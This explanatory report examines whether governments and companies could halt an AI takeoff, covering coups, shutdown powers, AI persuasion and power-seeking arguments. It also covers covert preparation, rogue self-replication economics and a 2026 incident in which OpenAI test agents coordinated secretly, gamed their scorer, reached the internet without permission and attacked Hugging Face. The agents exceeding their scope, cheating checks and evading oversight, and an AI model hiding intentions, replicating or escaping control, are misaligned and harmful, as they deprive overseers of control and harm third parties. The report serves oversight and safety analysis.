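Some of those in power might want a takeoff to continue because they expect to control the result. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the state running, and a coup can fail if they refuse. AI that could do these jobs would remove this check.

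"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could deploy military AI that was loyal to that leader rather than to the law. A developer could train hidden loyalties into a model that the army and other institutions later adopted. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else. The paper's proposed defences include audits for hidden loyalties and rules that stop any one person from having sole access to the best systems.

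This possibility weakens the fourth premise more than ordinary disagreement does. A leader who planned to take power with an AI system would need it to keep improving, and might also control the agency with the legal authority to stop it. Other elites would have strong reasons to resist, but they would have to find out while they still had the means to do so.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone plotting it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI did that work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to consider what people wanted, and people would have less bargaining power. Each replacement could look sensible to whoever made it, since a firm that kept slower human managers would lose business to firms that replaced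 them. The changes would also reinforce one another, because wealth produced by AI would pay for political influence and shape what people read.

Under these conditions, elites may never decide whether to block a takeoff. They would keep the formal power to refuse, but they would rely on AI for advice about using it and for most of what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues support this scenario with an argument rather than measurements, and voters or courts could interrupt the process at many points. Still, the scenario requires much weaker assumptions than a coup does.

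Some people in the industry may not regard this outcome as a loss. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an Axios report that some Anthropic employees had come to expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, objected to the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

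### RAND's exercises

The research organisation RAND has tested how officials might reason in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. Each session took two hours, and the players did not prepare.

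In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their motives.

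The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the right response in the second.

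Players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. In all four runs they tried to shut down infected systems, and in the second turn they tried to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. But they doubted that the government could carry out a coordinated shutdown, and they had no list of the infrastructure to unplug first.

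These results support the fourth premise when the threat is a rogue system that has already killed people. They support it much less when the target is an AI project, because the scenario included no profitable company to close and no rival about to overtake the United States. In every run, at least some players wanted a plan for continuing AI research during the crisis because they expected to need AI for defence. A real emergency could therefore lead a government to accelerate one project while fighting AI systems that another had built.

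The mix of players is a further limitation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in a single run, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Nobody risked a career or an election by giving the wrong answer. Smith and colleagues present the exercises as a way to find out what officials would need, not as a forecast of what they would do.

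### What companies and governments did in 2026

The events of 2026 are better evidence than a game, because the decisions cost real money. Companies made nearly all of them by choice.

| Month | What stopped | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 18 days for Fable 5 | US government |
| August | Some of OpenAI's training of its latest models | Two weeks; longer for its largest planned run | OpenAI |
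| August | Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| September | OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards | OpenAI |
| September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced | OpenAI |
| November | The main training run for Anthropic's next flagship | At least until January | Anthropic |

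OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and its September pause came after a model got round the company's safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's delay in November better supports the premise that those in power would agree to act, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed the run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not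 improved enough by January.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models. This is the first of these measures to directly slow the loop that drives a takeoff, in which AI models help build better ones. If a new model takes about three months to train, the wait lengthens each cycle by around 15%. Amodei called it a small first step.

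All these pauses lasted weeks or a few months, and the companies that announced them decided when to end them. No company had to hand over chips or give up a model for good. The pauses show that the people running leading projects will make some sacrifices for safety, which many sceptics doubted, but halting a takeoff would require far larger ones.

The calls for a general slowdown went further than the pauses. In an open letter, employees of AI companies had asked for slower development to allow time for better security and oversight. A comment in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* calls those aims a little vague and suggests more specific ones, such as better methods for seeing inside a model and a well-funded system of independent auditors.

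On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that included authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period.

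They did not all endorse the same thing. Altman promised to admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic had. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not stop a takeoff inside a company, and it would make one harder for outsiders to notice.

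The American and Chinese governments both saw Amodei's proposal for joint restraint mainly as a question of who would be ahead. President Trump rejected it. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and two weeks later Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". China's response was also hostile. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

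Their diplomacy was less hostile than these statements. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. RAND's players had wanted such a channel. It could help with the problem of blame if each country believed what the other told it, but it does not oblige either to stop anything.

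Four days later, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it lets the companies decide how fast to develop AI.

The June order against Anthropic remains the clear case of compulsion. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials tried persuasion first and used the export law only after Anthropic declined to hold its models back. A voluntary system depends on the company agreeing with the government about the danger, and in June the two disagreed. The warning to the government reportedly came from Amazon, even though Amazon has a large financial interest in Anthropic's success as an investor and a supplier of computing power.

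The same administration shut down a model over one reported flaw but refused to slow the whole industry. It acted when it could identify a company, a specific fault and an enemy who might exploit that fault. In a takeoff, a government might not be able to identify any of these until late.

The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions. Amodei now wants federal law to require companies to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, because he thinks only law can ensure that everyone complies. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

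### The case against shutdown powers

Some people who take the risks of AI seriously still oppose shutdown powers, in part because they worry about misuse. Thierer considers a mandatory kill switch over any communications technology extraordinarily dangerous in the wrong hands. According to Reason, an American proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed in 2010 partly because of fears for free speech.

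The Fable 5 case gives this worry some support. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, but nobody could rule it out, because the order applied no published standard.

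Anthropic's answer is to write the standard into law. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the company supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* responds instead that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. It also favours a treaty that would bar governments themselves from building superintelligence, and argues that a ban would intrude on few people today, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, but on many more if a laptop were one day enough.

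This second answer works better for a general ban on large training runs, which treats every developer alike, than for a power to switch off chosen models. A leader planning a coup might use that power to switch off everyone's AI but his own.

Another objection is that governments will act on false alarms. Sacks said that the jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. Outsiders could not judge who was right.

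Officials who shut down a popular service several times for nothing would lose the trust of courts, companies and voters, and might be unable to act when the danger was real. The usual argument for acting despite the risk of a false alarm is that a missed disaster would do far more harm. On this argument, if a missed takeoff would do a thousand times as much damage as a shutdown, and the shutdown would prevent it, a government should act whenever the probability of a real takeoff is above 0.1%. This calculation treats each alarm separately, so it leaves out the trust lost through repeated false alarms.

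Economic harm is the objection with the broadest appeal. Reason compares AI with commercial drones, where years of American paperwork helped China dominate the market. CEPA argues that the June order angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. This kind of harm comes mainly from interrupting services people already use, or from restraining one country's companies while others carry on. If countries agreed to limit training, they would avoid much of this harm, though they would delay any benefits from the next models.

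A legal kill switch might also give the public false assurance if it worked only on models that still obeyed their operators. It could create new weaknesses, since anyone who broke into a central shutdown system could turn off every service connected to it. Regular drills would reveal some of these faults, but they would not show whether officials would use the switch against a company that half the economy relied on.

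### Whether AI could talk them out of it

An AI system might also influence the people deciding whether to stop it. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than survey answers because donors give up money.

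*The Levers of Political Persuasion* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested how well 19 AI models could persuade about 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political questions. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Neither study tested officials deciding whether to shut down the system that was talking to them. Unlike most people deciding whether to give to charity, a minister deciding on a shutdown would have advisers arguing the other side, good reason to distrust the system, and far more to lose by being wrong. The experiments also measured how far individuals were persuaded, while a decision to halt a major project would normally involve a committee, lawyers and perhaps an allied government.

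These protections are weaker if officials do not know they are hearing from the system, such as when their staff use it to write briefings. The system could also delay action without completely changing anyone's mind, for example by encouraging a divided committee to ask for another study. If a takeoff compressed three years of progress into one, as Davidson has estimated, each month of delay would allow about three months of progress at the old pace.

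## Whether intelligence can make up for starting with few resources

An AI system could use any delay to get money, chips and human helpers of its own. If it got enough of them, refusing to supply it would not stop it, so the second premise of the blocking argument would be false for that system. But a rogue system would start with almost nothing, while the governments and companies opposing it would have nearly all the world's hardware, money and weapons. People who think it could succeed anyway claim that AI systems with very different goals would all have a reason to seek resources, and that a clever enough system could get them even if it started with very little.

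### Why different goals could lead to the same resources

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument for the first claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An intelligent system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal has a reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because these would help with almost any goal. Omohundro called this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless the designers deliberately counteract it.

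*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It also has reasons to copy itself to other machines and steal resources, and its goal gives it no reason not to.

In 2012, Nick Bostrom argued that certain intermediate aims would increase the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis.

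Thorstad (2026) replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the second half of Bostrom's claim does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system might likewise have several values, some of which restrain the others. Thorstad adds that predictions of catastrophe depend on a stronger claim, that many systems would want enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

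A system could get around a blockade with much less than that. One whose only goal was to keep running might need just enough money to rent a few dozen chips. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens predictions of catastrophe more than it weakens the claim that a rogue system would look for resources. A system with scruples, however, might look only for lawful ones.

Some researchers have tried to prove the thesis mathematically. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. To see the idea, suppose a patient agent can settle in any one of ten states, one of which is being shut down. If each state has a different reward and the rewards are shuffled at random, shutdown has the highest reward in a tenth of the shuffles. In the other nine tenths, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of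 this kind and conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, and a count of shuffles is weak evidence of which values training will produce. The count also depends on how we describe the options. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counted sheep for ever, the same theorem would imply that most agents prefer that network. Designers could then remove the danger very easily. If that seems too good to be true, it is probably because counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

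He is also less worried than Omohundro because language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it answered no. But a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it will act as an agent, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without authorisation.

Other philosophers defend weaker versions of the thesis. Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards certain choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that its argument makes no assumption about how goals are distributed, but concedes that we cannot predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but notes that we often cannot rank an agent's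 options by power unless we know its goals. He concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. If he is right, good behaviour from a system that is easy to stop tells us little about how a system that is hard to stop would behave.

### Preparing in secret

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an AI might take over in four phases. Researchers first build an AI that depends on them to improve it. It then becomes better than they are at designing AI and improves itself until it is superintelligent. In the third phase, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan and hides its intentions so that its programmers won't switch it off. It acts openly only in the fourth phase, when it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

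Covert preparation could weaken the argument that institutions would be able to block a takeoff. Officials would see only a useful and apparently obedient system, so they would have no reason to cut it off. By the time they had a reason, the system might have supplies they could not reach.

However, Bostrom's AI becomes superintelligent before it gathers outside resources, so his scenario relies on something close to a software-only takeoff. If a shortage of chips for experiments slowed the second phase, the system would start its secret preparations with more ordinary abilities and would be more likely to give itself away by mistake. Bostrom's conclusion about what a superintelligence could achieve also assumes that it has no intellectual peers and that people have not set up effective safeguards in advance.

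IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a system that does not age could prepare for far longer than people plan ahead. But waiting is risky. Developers often replace their best model within a year, and the successor might not share its predecessor's goals. Defences could also improve. A system would probably wait for decades only if it already had somewhere safe to wait.

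### How many copies the hardware could run

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI might not need to be superintelligent to overpower humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagined a system that could do anything a person working remotely could do. He then asked how many copies its developer could run with the computing power it had used for training. His figures, which he based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, were 10^30 calculations to train the system and 10^14 calculations per second to run one copy. That gives

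10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years of work. The developer could run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more hardware, and do research on how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

Karnofsky was describing a training run around 2036, about 2,000 times as large as the largest run of 2025. With a run of 5 × 10^26 calculations and the same amount of computation needed to run each copy, the estimate falls to about 160,000 copies, roughly the workforce of a large technology company. Amodei expects a number in between, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the clusters projected for about 2027 could run millions of copies of the model trained on them, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He adds that the copies might have to wait for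 the physical world or other software to respond.

All these copies would run on the developer's hardware. A rogue system could use them only if it controlled that hardware without the developer noticing. If it escaped, it would start with whatever it could rent or take.

Karnofsky considered the objection that people could unplug the servers. He agreed that this would hinder the AIs, but he thought a large population of them would probably find a way around it. They might use deception, threats or genuine promises to recruit human allies, who would rent property and servers for them. Authorities would find such a base hard to recognise because it would officially belong to people. The AIs might also stay on a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. Even if people ran only a few AIs, he thought a single escaped copy could be dangerous, because it would have little competition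 for the world's spare hardware.

He deliberately assumed that the AIs would want to overthrow humanity and would cooperate to do it. If most copies instead stayed loyal to the developer, the few that wanted to escape would have to hide from the millions of fast and capable workers in his scenario.

### From income to a population

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by the nonprofit METR, examines how an escaped population of AIs might grow. Several things must happen for the population to become large.

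1. A capable model gets out of its developer's control, through theft, escape or publication of the weights.
2. Copies of it earn money.
3. They turn the money into computing power, although they have no legal identity.
4. They hide enough of their machines to survive attempts to shut them down.
5. They add copies faster than they lose them.

METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents growing to a population equivalent to thousands or even millions of human workers. It estimated that the agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year by capturing a small share of the revenue from one existing type of online fraud.

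That income would not buy much hardware by industry standards. If an AI population spent $300 million a year renting H100s at $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year each, it could run about 17,000 of them. That is roughly 1% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and matching OpenAI would cost about $30 billion a year. A population that size could do serious harm, but the companies trying to stop it would have far more AI working for them.

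A rogue AI might also struggle to grow by honest work. If many companies can run the same model, competition will push the price of its labour down towards the cost of the chips. A rogue copy would earn no more than those companies do, and it would also have to pay to stay hidden. To make a profit, it would need to be better than the models its competitors could run, or to turn to crime, whose victims would complain to the police.

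The fifth condition also gives defenders a goal that doesn't require finding every copy. If the population would otherwise double every six months, authorities could hold it steady by shutting down half of it every six months. To eliminate it, they would have to shut down copies faster and then deal with the few that were hardest to find. Researchers have tested how well real models perform some of the steps in METR's chain, but growth depends just as much on prices and on how hard people search for copies.

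### The example of the conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, presented three early sixteenth-century campaigns as evidence that a small force could defeat a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and conquered an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand men when he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies who had more cannons than he did.

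Kokotajlo thinks better technology was only part of the explanation. The conquerors also had more experience dealing with unfamiliar peoples, and they were good at finding allies. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés led about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next fight, so a conqueror never has to be stronger than everyone else combined. He suggested that an AI could advise one human faction against another and end up as the real ruler.

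Several readers objected that disease was a major cause of these conquests. Smallpox killed many people in Mexico, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and fled the capital, and that it struck his allies too. He also pointed out that disease had nothing to do with Afonso's success. But Afonso took only ports, so the example least affected by disease is also the least complete conquest. Kokotajlo conceded that if disease did matter, the lesson might apply only to societies already in chaos.

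All three campaigns succeeded, which may make success look more common than it was. Kokotajlo says he predicted there would be a third such conqueror before he had heard of Afonso, but anyone who searches for conquerors will mostly find those who succeeded. He guessed that between six and a dozen other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died, and Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same. Most of those expeditions never found an empire to attack, so they are weak evidence about the odds of defeating one. A system that could copy itself might survive many failures, unless the first ones alerted everyone.

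The conquistadors also had support beyond their own small forces. Kokotajlo acknowledges that claiming to represent a great state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience with each emperor. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. A rogue system could not count on such reinforcements. The Spaniards could also find food wherever people farmed, whereas an AI needs electricity and chips from an industrial economy that its opponents run.

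In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant noted that the peoples of Mexico were already hostile to one another and were looking for allies of their own. On this reading, a large local coalition defeated the Aztecs with Spanish help, and the Spaniards took control of the coalition afterwards. If so, the conquest is weaker evidence of what 500 men can do, but it is no more reassuring for institutions that hope to block a takeoff. Rival states are divided too, and each might want a powerful system on its own side.

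### The sceptics' case

Robin Hanson has long doubted that one small project could outgrow the rest of the world. In his debate with Yudkowsky, and again in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to Bostrom's book, he argued that capability usually comes from many modest improvements, which people all over the world find and learn from one another. A project that kept to itself would have to produce most of its improvements alone. If it traded with others, they would also become richer and more capable as it grew.

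A project that produces $10 billion a year would have to grow ten-thousandfold, or a little over thirteen doublings, to match a world economy of about $100 trillion. At one doubling a year, institutions would have more than a decade to notice. To finish within a month, the project would have to double about every two days. Kokotajlo would answer that the project need not match the whole world, because a conqueror can turn part of the world against the rest. Hanson's objection is strongest against a system that has to win by production alone.

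The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the link between intelligence and power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where power means the ability to change one's environment. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors could, mainly because they have better technology, not better brains. Similarly, an AI's power would depend largely on what people connected it to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. They also recommend giving it no more access than it needs, auditing it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong.

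Bostrom's covert phase challenges part of this. A system hiding its intentions would behave well in minor jobs in order to get major ones, so a good record would not prove that it was safe. Limits on access are a better safeguard because they don't depend on knowing its intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's success in outperforming professional charity canvassers casts some doubt on that prediction, although many donors are glad to have given, so donating may not have been against their interests.

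In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, AI systems gain people's trust, build up their own industrial base and kill almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the attackers' abilities advance enormously while everybody else's defences hardly change. He argues that a civilisation with that much AI should also be much better at detecting diseases, cleaning the air and fixing software flaws. People could also have their own AI assistants to warn them when another system was trying to manipulate them.

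This is a strong reply to any scenario in which a single brilliant system appears in a world otherwise like today's. But the defenders' AI must be nearly as capable as the attacker and already in use when the attack comes, and hospitals and power companies are often slow to install even free security updates. It must also be on the defenders' side. Karnofsky argued that a balance of power among AI systems would not protect people if the systems shared goals and cooperated against humans. Buterin's greater optimism depends on the assumption that they would not.

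### What chess can and can't show

Chess is one of the few places where we can measure skill against material. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the program Komodo, which started each one without one of its knights. He won 5–1. The standard rating formula predicts that a player rated *d* points above an opponent will score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game. Komodo's rating was roughly 900 points higher than Smerdon's, which with equal material would give the program more than 99% of the points. Smerdon's actual score is what the formula predicts for a player rated about 280 points above his opponent. By this measure, the missing knight cost Komodo about 1,200 rating points. The figure is very rough, because six games are few and the ratings of programs and people are not on quite the same scale.

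Better play can overcome some of this handicap. The developers of another program, Leela, later trained versions to play without a piece, and the one that starts without a knight has beaten grandmasters in fast games. It tends to avoid equal trades, which help the side with more pieces, and to create positions that people find difficult. So how large a deficit a program can overcome depends partly on how well it exploits its opponent's weaknesses. But a program with only a king and three pawns against a full set of pieces would lose to any competent amateur.

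A real conflict would differ from chess in ways that help both sides. An AI could try to acquire more resources, persuade people on the other side to help it, and hide its actions or the fact that a conflict had begun, none of which a chess program can do. Humans could ask other AI systems for advice or try to switch the AI off, which the rules of chess don't allow.

### When each side would be right

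How far a rogue system could get depends first on how capable it is compared with the AI its opponents use. A rogue copy of an open model would typically face defenders who have far more chips and models a few months ahead of it. A system that escaped from a leading developer might be better than anything the defenders had, at least until they trained or obtained a model as good.

Time matters as much as skill. Growing from 17,000 chips to the 1.7 million that OpenAI used would take between six and seven doublings. A population that doubled every six months would need more than three years, during which its electricity use, purchases or crimes would probably attract attention. One that doubled every two weeks would need only about three months, but it would have to buy or take over hardware at a pace suppliers would find hard to overlook. Rapid acquisition would therefore require a system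 that could make large profits, find people willing to act for it and conceal both.

The sceptics are right if growth on that scale is easy to notice, if most AI systems keep serving the people who run them, and if defenders start using those systems before an attack. Their case is weakest when the system starts with plenty of resources. For example, a system that secretly controlled much of the work inside a leading developer's data centres would already have the chips, the electricity and a legitimate company to pay for them.

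## What AI systems have obtained without permission, and how soon it was noticed

An escaped AI system would have to get hold of other people's computers and keep them before anyone cut it off. Researchers have tested AI models on parts of this task in controlled tests. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic also did parts of it outside such tests, though no one intended them to. These incidents bear on the blocking argument's third premise, that the institutions holding the resources would notice in time to act.

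### Tests of self-replication

Self-replication means an AI system copies itself to other machines and keeps the copies running without human help. To do this, the system must obtain computing capacity elsewhere, transfer its weights there, and keep the copy running. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures these abilities separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench.

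AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers tests on that autumn's leading models and earlier ones. Success rates on the self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But AISI had seen the improvement only in controlled, simplified environments, and it thought the models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The models still struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources, the steps that matter most for getting round a blockade. AISI had no evidence yet of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

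A model can do well on separate tasks and still rarely complete the whole sequence. Suppose replication takes five independent steps, and a model has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four and a 5% chance of completing the fifth. Its average score would be 73%, but it would complete all five only about 3% of the time. Improvement on the weakest step therefore matters much more than improvement in the average.

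*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether a model could break into another computer, copy a set of weights to it, and start the copy running with the software and instructions it needed to act as an agent. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. The older Opus 4 succeeded in 6%, and GPT-5 never succeeded. A successful copy could then attack a new target and copy itself again.

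These closed models were copying the weights of Qwen, an open model family. To copy themselves, they would first have to steal their own weights, whereas a Qwen model could download its own. The larger of the two Qwen models that Air and colleagues tested succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts. The smaller one reached 33% and needed only one A100, a chip from 2020.

Whether copies would spread depends on how many times each one can try to replicate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and a copy makes *k* attempts before somebody shuts it down, it leaves *kq* successors on average, and the population tends to grow only if *kq* is above one. That takes four attempts at a success rate of 33% and seventeen at 6%. Slow detection allows more attempts, so even a poor replicator can become dangerous.

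The test machines had both a suitable security flaw and enough hardware to run the model. A much smaller share of machines on the internet would have both, and an owner might notice that an expensive chip was suddenly busy. The experiment is good evidence that models can now copy a model onto a badly defended computer, but much weaker evidence that the copies could keep running there.

### The attack on Hugging Face

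The most serious known incident began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each working on a task in a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets could not be exploited in the permitted way, and agents given those targets started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages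 and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

They attacked it mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, hoping to fool it. Although the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, over 90% of those active on the board at its height quickly joined in. They acquired access and information because these would help with another goal, much as Omohundro had predicted. Nothing in this account suggests that they were trying to escape from OpenAI or gain power for its own sake.

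OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the problem back to April:

- **20 April:** Agents write their first known file to an internal store of software packages, which they later use to communicate.
- **12 May:** An agent leaves a message there asking for a missing file. Others soon find such notes and add their own.
- **26 May:** Agents in training get onto the internet and write to Hugging Face with other people's leaked credentials. At about the same time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
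- **26 June:** Agents gain administrator control of the software store.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the test, but the on-call responders advise that they don't need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After the overloaded store fails, staff discover that agents have taken it over. They shut it down and rebuild it.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. Agents are back on the internet the next day.
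- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it.
- **19 July:** A further alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and it tells the public the next day.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They went from the first of those processes to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. An organisation that reviewed its security alerts once a day could have missed the entire escalation.

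OpenAI had more than 13 hours, however, because its monitoring tool raised an alert one day after the agents took over the software store and two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on. Even after 5 July, the incident-response leaders did not realise how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the software flaws and restarted the tests.

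OpenAI was also slow to suspect itself. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role after finding Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. When it asked for them to be cancelled, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them after the attack.

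By then the attack had largely stopped for reasons other than OpenAI's intervention. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they identified. The attack had also produced little that would help fool the scorer, so the remaining agents stopped pursuing it. It might have continued if the runs had been longer or the agents had found something more useful on Hugging Face's servers.

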